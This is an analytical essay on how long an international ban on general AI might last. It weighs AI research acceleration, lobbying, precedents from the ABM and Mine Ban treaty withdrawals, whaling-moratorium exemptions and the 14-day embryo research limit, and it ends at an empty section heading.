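But AI can speed up research a lot without replacing the researchers. METR also studied the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.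 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she adds that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

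A secret project would have far fewer chips and people than Anthropic, and might not get the same benefit. Even so, the gap is now narrow for research with results that a computer can check. If a ban left today's models in use, the temptation to break it would probably start well below the highest in the table but well above 5%. Training limits would stop most further improvement in the models themselves, but people could still find better ways to prompt them, which MIRI's draft doesn't count as a method of creating frontier models.

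If AI took over the remaining research, q could rise very quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that fully automated researchers might produce dramatically better AI within months by improving software on a fixed stock of chips. The main obstacles are the compute needed for experiments and the time needed to train each new model. Forethought thinks better algorithms could reduce both problems. But its analysis assumes that companies are free to pursue progress, and a strict training limit would hold them back.

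### Dependence on AI and company lobbying

Even if no country wanted to cheat, support for a ban could change as people came to rely on AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects the drawbacks of restraint to become more visible as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. People may want better medical tools or become attached to AI companions, and investors will have paid for data centres expecting models to keep improving. Unemployment and misuse could instead increase support for the ban. Barnett considers dependence on AI difficult to reverse.

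People who rely on an existing model lose nothing under a ban that leaves it running, but their interests conflict with the ban if enforcement threatens the model. MIRI's draft treaty would require data centres to switch off their AI chips if inspectors could no longer be sure what the chips were doing. A government might tolerate this in the treaty's first year, but would find it much harder once hospitals and banks depended on those chips.

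Dependence could also make sanctions more effective. The draft would deny chips to countries outside the treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also cut off those countries' remote access to AI models. A country whose economy depended on imported AI services would have a lot to lose, so S would be higher. The threat would do little to deter the United States or China, which have their own models and data centres.

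AI companies are the most obvious opponents of a ban. Barnett points out that their leaders rose to their positions partly by believing in the benefits of advanced AI, and expects them to lobby against restraint as they already do against regulation. They may also use their own models to persuade the public. Barnett cites a case where an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. He considers company influence reversible, but expects it and public dependence on AI to reinforce each other.

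Under a ban, some of the same companies would make their money from legal tools, which might change their interests. Aguirre thinks many technology companies haven't realised that general AI would eventually replace them too, and he is baffled that venture capitalists would want a technology that could wipe out their start-ups. A company selling medical AI might come to support the ban because general AI could replace it, but a company that expected to build general AI first would still have a strong reason to lobby for repeal.

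## How states leave arms treaties, from the ABM Treaty to the Mine Ban Treaty

A government could probably leave an international AI ban just by giving notice, whereas a company that wanted a ban repealed would have to persuade a government. Most arms control treaties let members leave legally, even if the treaty has no end date. Since 2001, the United States has left three such treaties, as well as the Iran nuclear deal, and five European countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty.

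### The ABM Treaty's thirty years

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. If one country could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would probably build more of them, so the two governments hoped that banning the defences would slow the race in offensive weapons. Each could keep two small sites of up to 100 interceptors, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. Like an AI ban, the treaty restricted development as well as finished systems, because both countries agreed not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

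Article XV of the ABM Treaty gave the treaty "unlimited duration". It also let either the United States or the Soviet Union leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing country had to describe the events, but nobody else had to agree with its judgement.

For a long time, leaving the ABM Treaty offered little benefit. The United States built its one permitted site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976 after a few months because it offered little protection. President Reagan wanted a much larger defence, partly in space, but the technology was far from ready. The treaty also survived a serious violation. It required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. American officials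 complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

By the late 1990s both the threat and the technology had changed. American officials thought North Korea, Iran and Iraq might soon have missiles that could reach the United States, and they weren't sure the fear of retaliation would deter them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*. President Clinton planned to put 100 interceptors in Alaska, enough to stop perhaps 20 missiles, and asked Russia to amend the ABM Treaty to allow this. Russia refused, partly because it thought the Americans could easily expand the system later. In September 2000, after interceptors had missed their targets in two of three tests, Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president.

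Russia's refusal to amend the ABM Treaty may have shortened the treaty's life. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted longer when they were easy to amend, and an amended treaty might have given the Americans enough of what they wanted. But some members of Congress wanted no treaty at all. In 1997 Clinton signed a memorandum naming Russia and three other former Soviet republics as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. He never sent the memorandum to the Senate, partly because he feared that senators would reject it to kill the treaty.

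George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and within four months had made missile defence a national security priority, which probably meant leaving the ABM Treaty (Rusten 2010, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty*). His officials spent most of the year trying to persuade Russia to leave at the same time. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would only discuss ending it (Boese, *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*).

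Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. The American note, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction and alluded to the attacks of 11 September. Those attacks may have made the exit easier to defend, but they can't have been the original reason, because Bush's plans were clear by May. Joe Biden, then a senator, doubted that the threats met the "supreme interests" standard, but called this a "nice legal argument" that probably wouldn't stop the president. Thirty-one House members sued, arguing that Bush needed Congress's approval. A judge dismissed the case at the end of 2002, six months after the United States had left the treaty.

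The new threat and technology led the United States to leave the ABM Treaty only after George W. Bush succeeded Clinton. But missile defence already had support in both parties. Congress had voted in 1999 to deploy a national defence as soon as the technology allowed, and Clinton had signed the law. A Democratic successor who couldn't get Russia to agree to amendments might have faced the same choice between the treaty and missile defence a few years later.

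### What followed the American exit

Leaving the ABM Treaty did the United States much less harm than opponents of the move had predicted. Russian officials had warned that more than 30 other agreements could collapse. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia abandoned one agreement, START II. Boese (2002) points out in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* that START II had never come into force and that Bush and Putin had signed a replacement in May. One American expert who had expected an international "storm of protest" conceded in a Carnegie Endowment (2002) commentary that "the world went on without a hiccup".

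Russia could stay calm about the American withdrawal. Putin told Russians that their missiles could already get past any defence. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) reports that his defence minister called the American system "virtual". The United States started building its Alaskan silos in June 2002 and didn't put an interceptor in one until July 2004, so Russia had at least two years to see what the Americans would build before it had to respond.

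The long-term effects of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty are harder to judge. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* reports that Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in March 2018 and justified them largely by the withdrawal. Existing American defences couldn't have stopped Russia's large arsenal, but Russia was worried about future ones. Russia might also have built the weapons for other reasons and used the withdrawal as an excuse.

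The exit had seemed very unlikely a few years earlier. In 1995, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published a recommendation to overturn the treaty. At the foundation's event *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, the host recalled that people "thought we were out of our minds" to believe the country could get out. A supporter of the exit, writing in The Washington Times (2012), concluded that it is "extremely difficult" to leave a ratified agreement, even one with an exit clause. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of an AI ban, because opponents of the ABM Treaty needed years to win the argument inside the United States. Once they had won it, though, the treaty lasted only six more months.

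### The INF Treaty, Open Skies, Iran and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, with no end date. In 2014 President Obama's administration accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, but it stayed in the treaty and pressed Russia to comply. His successor, President Trump, treated the violation as a reason to leave. He announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and began the formal process in February 2019. The American Foreign Policy Council describes this as an attempt to increase the pressure after continued Russian denials. Trump also objected that China, which had never been a party, could build these missiles without limit.

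The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. Trump withdrew the United States in November 2020, after years of American complaints that Russia was restricting some flights. This was another long-running violation that the previous president had tolerated. Biden criticised the withdrawal as a candidate but decided as president not to rejoin. Russia left in December 2021.

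The United States left the Iran nuclear deal almost entirely because its government had changed. Iran had agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and international inspectors repeatedly found that it was keeping to the limits. Trump withdrew anyway in May 2018. The deal was easy to leave because Obama had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. Biden tried to revive the agreement and failed. By then Iran had gained experience with advanced centrifuges, which no new agreement could undo.

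New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It would have expired in February 2021, but a change of government saved it when Biden agreed to a five-year extension within two weeks of taking office. The treaty allowed no further extension, and relations became much worse after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Drozdenko (2026) writes in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* that Russia tried to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

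Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the United States never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, called a treaty with "only one nuclear power" inappropriate, according to RFE/RL, with China in mind as well as Russia. But nobody had to make the case for leaving New START, because it had a fixed expiry date. A government that wanted to end an indefinite AI ban would at least have to do so openly.

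Nothing has replaced New START. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the United States is still not negotiating with Russia or China. The day after the meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026).

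### The Mine Ban Treaty

The norm set by the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 seemed to have strengthened over time. The treaty's members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million of them, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years the major countries outside the treaty mostly avoided using these mines.

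In March 2025 ministers from Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote for withdrawal, in April. The Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban* describes these moves as the first reversals by any member. Finland's government made a similar recommendation, also in April. This fits well with Schmidt's finding that one departure makes others more likely, though all five countries were also responding to the same threat.

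The Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The withdrawals took effect six months later, on 27 December for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland, according to MAG, a charity that clears mines. The treaty had 166 members before they left. Lebanon has since joined and none of the five has returned, which leaves 162 members, the figure in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

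The exits from the Mine Ban Treaty had broad domestic support. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave, and Lithuania's voted 107 to none, with three abstentions. No opponent of the treaty had to be elected first. Most of the politicians who voted to leave had supported the ban when they felt safer, and changed their minds because Russia had invaded Ukraine and was using mines there. But a threat from Russia doesn't always lead a country to leave, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty.

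Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a country that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out remains bound by the treaty until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied in December that the treaty doesn't allow this, as Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, has found that Ukraine has been using mines. The wartime rule therefore kept Ukraine legally bound without making it comply. It may also have given Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave early, because a country already at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends. An AI ban that forbade members to leave during a crisis could have the same effect.

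These countries had to destroy their stockpiles of mines as members of the treaty, and leaving didn't restore them. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to start making new mines. Abramson also describes how much American policy has varied without a treaty. The Biden administration restricted the use of mines in 2022 but sent some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025, a single memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the limits on where American forces could use them.

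### Research on leaders and broken commitments

These cases are famous because treaties ended, so we can't use them to estimate how often a new government leaves one. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied a similar question about military alliances. They compared alliances during periods with and without a change of leader, and distinguished new leaders who relied on much the same social groups as their predecessors from those who relied on different ones. A president who succeeds a member of the same party would usually be in the first category, while a revolutionary who overthrows a king would be in the second.

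In non-democratic countries, a new leader was more likely to violate an alliance if their base of support differed from the previous leader's. This effect did not appear in democracies. One explanation is that democratic institutions make policy harder to change, because a new leader still has to deal with legislators, courts and voters who may support the old commitment.

If the same is true of AI agreements, an American election might be less dangerous to them than it looks. A routine change of leader in China might not matter much either, since the next leader will probably also come from the Communist Party and depend on similar groups, but a revolution would matter more.

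The ABM and Iran cases don't quite contradict this research, which is better evidence that democracies comply with treaties than that they stay in them. Leeds and colleagues studied violations, and a country that gives six months' notice under an exit clause hasn't violated the treaty. They also studied alliances, which usually protect both members. An arms treaty prevents a country from having a weapon it might want, so a new leader could have more to gain by leaving one.

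Changes other than a new leader matter too. *Terminating Alliances* (2007), an earlier study by Leeds and Burcu Savun of bilateral alliances from 1816 to 1944, found that states were more likely to break an alliance after something changed its value to them, such as a shift in military power or a new alliance with another state. *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, examined about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945. It found that countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members or when others had already left, and that nationalism was not the main cause. The Mine Ban exits seem to fit this pattern, since the governments didn't object to treaties in general and four of the five acted together.

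### How many elections a treaty survives

Most treaties, including those that eventually end, survive most elections. The ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty each lasted through seven American presidential elections, and the United States left each after the eighth. The ABM Treaty survived three changes of party in the White House before George W. Bush took office, including the one that brought in Reagan, who wanted the defences the treaty banned. The United States is still in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, after fifteen presidential elections.

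One exit in eight elections is a 12.5% chance per presidential term. At that rate, an AI ban would have about a 4% chance of lasting 25 terms, or a century. That is too pessimistic as a general estimate, because it comes from two treaties that failed, and Helfer's figures suggest a much lower rate for treaties in general. But an AI ban would probably be more like the ABM Treaty than the average treaty, since it would forbid something that powerful people in at least one member country wanted to build. Even if the true rate were a tenth of the ABM Treaty's, or 1.25% per term, the ban would have a 73% chance of lasting a century.

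Elections explain little about these withdrawals without the circumstances that made leaving attractive. The United States left the ABM Treaty because of North Korea, Iran and Iraq, which were not parties to it. The five European countries left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia, which was also not a party. American officials complained that neither the INF Treaty nor New START limited China. An AI ban that bound only the United States and China would become vulnerable in the same way once other countries or private groups could afford to build general AI.

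A threat from outside wouldn't always be a reason to leave a ban on general AI. Finland can reasonably think its own mines would help defend it if Russia lays mines. But if another country is building an AI that nobody can control, building a second one doesn't help. Leaders might still want one if they expected to control it.

### How quickly an exit could become irreversible

After the exits from the ABM and INF treaties, other governments could see what the departing country was building and had time to respond. That was partly because nuclear arsenals are so large that a few new missiles or interceptors don't give a country a decisive advantage. The United States took more than two years after leaving the ABM Treaty to put an interceptor in a silo. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, but it did not yet have an arsenal of them.

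A country that left an AI ban could move quickly if it still had its data centres, as it would under MIRI's draft. With 100,000 H100s running efficiently, it could reach the draft's top training limit in less than three hours, and a hundred times that limit in about twelve days. A real project would also need staff, data and many smaller experiments, which could take months. But a country that could prepare during the notice period might have very little left to do when the period ended. A treaty that made members destroy their chips would be more like the Mine Ban Treaty, whose former members have to start producing mines again.

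The United States has not returned to any of the three arms treaties it left, though countries often rejoin international organisations. A later government could in principle negotiate a new ABM or INF treaty, because missiles can be dismantled, but it couldn't undo an uncontrollable AI or a published training method in the same way.

Six months' notice would work differently in an AI ban. When the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, Russia could treat the decision as a disappointment and carry on negotiating. If the United States gave notice that it was leaving an AI ban, China would have to assume that a decisive training run could begin as soon as the notice expired, and it would have a strong reason to start preparing its own at once. The ban could collapse during the notice period, while both countries were still legally bound by it. An announced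 exit would still be less dangerous than a secret violation, because other governments would have six months to offer concessions, threaten sanctions or persuade the departing country to stay.

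## Exemptions in the whaling moratorium

A government that dislikes a treaty can sometimes use an exemption instead of leaving, as Norway, Japan and Iceland have done under the moratorium on commercial whaling. The moratorium is a good comparison for an AI ban because governments adopted it as a pause with no end date. It has lasted forty years, and some whaling has continued throughout.

### A pause that nobody lifted

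Governments regulate whaling through the International Whaling Commission (IWC) under a 1946 convention. On 23 July 1982, its members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, all eight members that still had whaling industries, except Spain, voted against the ban. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule* set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 Antarctic season onwards, and required the commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits.

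The review never brought commercial quotas back. Scientists devised a method for calculating safe catches, and the commission accepted it in 1994, but members couldn't agree on inspection rules. Some governments had also stopped judging whaling only by whether whale stocks could sustain it. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that at that year's meeting the British fisheries minister, John Gummer, spoke of "the barbarity of the past" and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to lift the moratorium.

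The voting rules also helped the moratorium last, because changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. The moratorium narrowly won that majority in 1982, and its opponents have never won one since. If all 89 current members voted, 23 could keep the limits at zero.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a conditional AI ban to last, but it might also make governments reluctant to sign one. A country that joined on the understanding that the ban would end once general AI was safe could find, decades later, that the other members had found other reasons to keep it.

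### Four ways to keep whaling

Norway can legally hunt whales commercially because it formally objected to the moratorium. Under the convention, a new rule doesn't bind a member that objects in time, and Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union also did so. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, but Norway's objection and the one Russia inherited from the Soviet Union still stand, according to the International Whaling Commission. Norway stopped commercial whaling after 1987 anyway, then resumed in 1993. Russia has the same legal right but hasn't hunted commercially since the Soviet fleet's last Antarctic season, in 1986–87.

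Japan gave up its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista. It then turned to another exemption, Article VIII of the convention, which lets any government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research and choose how many. The convention also allows the meat to be sold. The catch was much smaller at first. Japan's Antarctic fleet killed 1,941 minke whales in its last commercial season and 273 in its first research season, a year later.

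Iceland hadn't objected in time, so it used research permits as well. It killed about 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling. Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it didn't accept the moratorium. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Mexico refused to recognise Iceland as a member on those terms and that the Netherlands also objected. Iceland stayed in the IWC anyway, with the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982, and restarted commercial whaling in 2006.

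In 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan withdrew from the commission in mid-2019 and began hunting commercially in its own waters. It also gave up its Antarctic hunt, which had depended on the research exemption. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018, when it was still a member, to about 290 a year from 2020 to 2022.

### The 2014 judgment on scientific whaling

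In May 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over the second phase of its Antarctic research programme, known as JARPA II. Japan aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each year under the programme. Australia argued that this was commercial whaling presented as research.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The second question covered matters such as how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, how many whales it caught and what it published. The judges didn't try to decide whether the research was good science, or whether Japanese officials really wanted the meat. Selling meat didn't disqualify a programme, but a government couldn't kill more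 whales than the research required in order to fund it.

JARPA II passed the first part and failed the second. Japan had roughly doubled its target for minke whales, although the new programme's aims overlapped heavily with the old one's. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. The fleet caught only 103 minke whales in 2012–13 and never caught a humpback, yet Japan didn't revise its objectives or targets. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", and it ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II.

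Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, pointed out that the order didn't affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the convention's requirements. Japan's fleet caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15. It then returned under a new research programme and killed between 333 and 335 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. Each season's catch was less than half of JARPA II's target, but more than the fleet had caught in any of the four seasons before the judgment, when protesters' ships often obstructed it.

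An AI ban could easily produce the same dispute. A conditional ban needs safety research, and a government that wanted a more capable model could describe a large training run as just that. The court's test would be useful because inspectors wouldn't have to guess anyone's motives. They could ask why the study needed such a large model and whether a smaller one would do.

Delay would be a bigger problem. The case took three years and ten months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall about 67-fold in that time, so governments would have to apply the test before training started. The whaling convention only requires governments to show proposed permits to the IWC's scientists for comment, while MIRI's draft treaty would require inspectors' approval for runs above its lower limit. Requiring approval avoids the delay, but only if the developer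 declares the run.

### Catches by route

In the early 1960s whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year. Shrinking stocks and tighter quotas had cut the catch to somewhere above 10,000 by the 1982 vote, so the moratorium did not cause most of the decline. The figures below come from the International Whaling Commission's list of catches, with each Antarctic season counted in the year it began. They leave out hunting by indigenous communities, which the moratorium allows, and the few illegal catches.

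| Route | 1986 | 1991 | 2005 | 2018 | 2022 | Total, 1985–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal objection | 6,176 | 0 | 639 | 454 | 581 | 27,702 |
| Research permits | 185 | 288 | 1,282 | 640 | 0 | 18,557 |
| Iceland's reservation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 152 | 148 | 1,454 |
| Japan outside the IWC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 270 | 1,136 |
| All routes | 6,361 | 288 | 1,921 | 1,246 | 999 | 48,849 |

Norway killed 16,127 of the whales taken under objection. Soviet and Japanese whalers killed most of the others in the first two seasons, before they stopped using their objections. Japan also killed 17,637 of the whales taken under research permits.

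The catch rose almost sevenfold between 1991 and 2005, but by 2022 it had fallen by nearly half. In 2005, Norway's commercial hunt was well established and Japan's research programme was just doubling its target, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that the exemptions were destroying the moratorium. A ban that has started to weaken doesn't always keep weakening, so fifteen or twenty years of bad figures for an AI ban wouldn't prove that it would collapse, provided that nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime.

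### Japan, Norway and Iceland in 2026

Norwegian whalers caught 418 minke whales in 2026, about a quarter of their quota of 1,641, according to the Czech news agency report *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (ČTK, 2026). Norway has a legal exemption from the moratorium, and its government allows whalers to kill about four times as many whales as they do.

Iceland's only active whaling company, Hvalur, left its 2024 and 2025 quotas unused because it couldn't find a market (Hivert, 2026, *The return of whale hunting in Iceland stirs public debate*). It resumed whaling in 2026 and caught 93 fin whales (Iceland Review, 2026, *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales*) against a quota of 150. The Icelandic government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently. Hvalur's chief executive, Kristján Loftsson, expects the company to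 survive it, because parliament has discussed such bills several times and "every time it ended in nothing" (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*). In a recent poll, 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it.

Japan still hunts whales commercially outside the IWC. In 2024, its whaling company put a new factory ship into service, and Japan added fin whales to the species it hunts. When the ship visited Hakata port in August 2026, the company said it hoped to encourage more local people to eat whale, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026).

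The moratorium itself looks secure for now. At the IWC's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that could have led to the return of commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, as Alberts reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

### Why the exemptions didn't destroy the ban

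The moratorium could survive nearly 49,000 exempt kills because each one did limited harm. Killing one minke whale doesn't make the next easier to catch, and whales reproduce, so the ban could recover from a decade with many kills. The hazard calculations for an AI ban don't allow for such a recovery if a violation is irreversible.

The exemptions may even have helped the moratorium last. If the convention had forced Norway and Japan to accept the zero limits, they might have left in the 1980s and set up a rival organisation. Instead they stayed, reported their catches and submitted their research plans to the IWC's scientists, and Japan did so for more than thirty years. Nobody can be sure what they would have done otherwise, but Iceland did leave, and it came back only on terms that let it go on whaling.

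For general AI, this reasoning holds only for exemptions whose worst outcome is limited. A ban could probably tolerate many medical models slightly larger than the rules allowed, but it couldn't tolerate many attempts at general AI, even under a research permit. Suppose an exemption led to ten large training runs a year for 37 years, or 370 in all. For a 90% chance that none of them produced something uncontrollable, the risk from each run would have to be below about 1 in 3,500. Nobody knows how to measure a risk that small before training a model. Unlike a whale hunt, an exempt run could also make the next one more dangerous, because its developers could learn from it.

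An exemption like Norway's would be the worst kind for an AI ban. The IWC could adopt a strict rule over the protests of its main whaling countries because they were free to opt out. An AI treaty that let the United States or China do the same might be easier to adopt, but it would exempt one of the two countries that it is most important to restrain.

### Falling demand for whale meat

Exemptions also did less damage because fewer people wanted to use them. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s, and eat only a few thousand now. Smaller catches explain some of that fall, so the unused quotas are better evidence of weak demand. Norwegian and Icelandic whalers could legally have caught more but didn't find it worthwhile.

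The moratorium may have caused some of the fall in demand for whale meat. Whale was cheap, ordinary food in Japan after the Second World War, but people who grew up after 1987 rarely ate it and had plenty of other meat. If bans can weaken demand for what they forbid, a ban on general AI might be more likely to last. But most AI proposals would leave existing models in use, which would probably sustain demand for better ones. Whale meat also had good substitutes before the moratorium began, whereas permitted tools might take decades to become a good substitute for general AI.

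Weak demand hasn't ended the whaling industry, either. Hvalur, an Icelandic whaling company, employs about 150 people during the season and has survived several attempts to ban its business, though more Icelanders oppose whaling than support it. AI companies would have far more money and many more customers at the start of a ban.

Countries also don't compete in whaling as they do in AI. Norway's catch gives Spain no reason to start hunting again. If anything, it reduces the market for Spanish whale meat. But if one country used a research exemption to get close to general AI, its rivals would probably want the same exemption, even if they hadn't wanted it before.

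## Moving the limits on embryo research and germline editing

Scientists who run into a legal limit can ask lawmakers to move it, which may weaken a ban more than an exemption would. In 2016, biologists came close to the limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and some have been asking for a higher one since. Britain and the Netherlands haven't agreed to one yet. Most countries with rules on the subject ban starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, and the first scientist known to have done so went to prison.

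### Why the limit is fourteen days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. The British government later asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for IVF and embryo research. In 1984 the committee proposed letting scientists study a human embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Around day 15, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and shows where the body will form. After that an embryo can no longer split into identical twins, so some people think this is the earliest point at which an individual exists.

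Warnock also wanted a rule that was easy to check. "Everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records," she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. She accepted that the number was somewhat arbitrary, though the committee hadn't chosen it at random.

Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator the Act created, says research on an embryo must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The Act also gave scientists permission to do research within the limit. In 1985 MPs had voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped nearly all embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 they voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under the new rules. Scientists gave up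 little by accepting the limit, because nobody could then keep an embryo alive in a dish for anything like 14 days.

The Netherlands adopted the same limit in its Embryo Act of 2002. In a letter to the Senate (Ministerie van VWS, *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, 2026), the health minister said that the argument about twins had played no part in the government's original case for the limit. The government had mainly cited the international consensus. The minister acknowledged that the limit had not restricted science at the time, and that this had affected how the government weighed research against protecting embryos.

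### When laboratories reached the limit

For decades, human embryos rarely survived in the laboratory for much more than a week. In May 2016, teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York reported that they had grown them for 12 to 13 days. Both teams stopped to stay within the 14-day limit, although no American federal law required the New York team to do so.

Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It wanted each country to discuss the question publicly before scientists went ahead.

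Proposals for a new limit soon followed. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, and the HFEA did the same in November 2024. Under the HFEA's plan, scientists would apply for permission to go beyond 14 days on each project (PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Parliament would have to change the law first, and in July 2025 a health minister said the government had no current plans to change it (Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments*).

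On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days for embryo research. That would give scientists more scope to study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Scientists would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would make that limit a condition of their licence. The recommended maximum is two days longer than the one proposed earlier, and Parliament has not voted on either.

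### The law in late 2026

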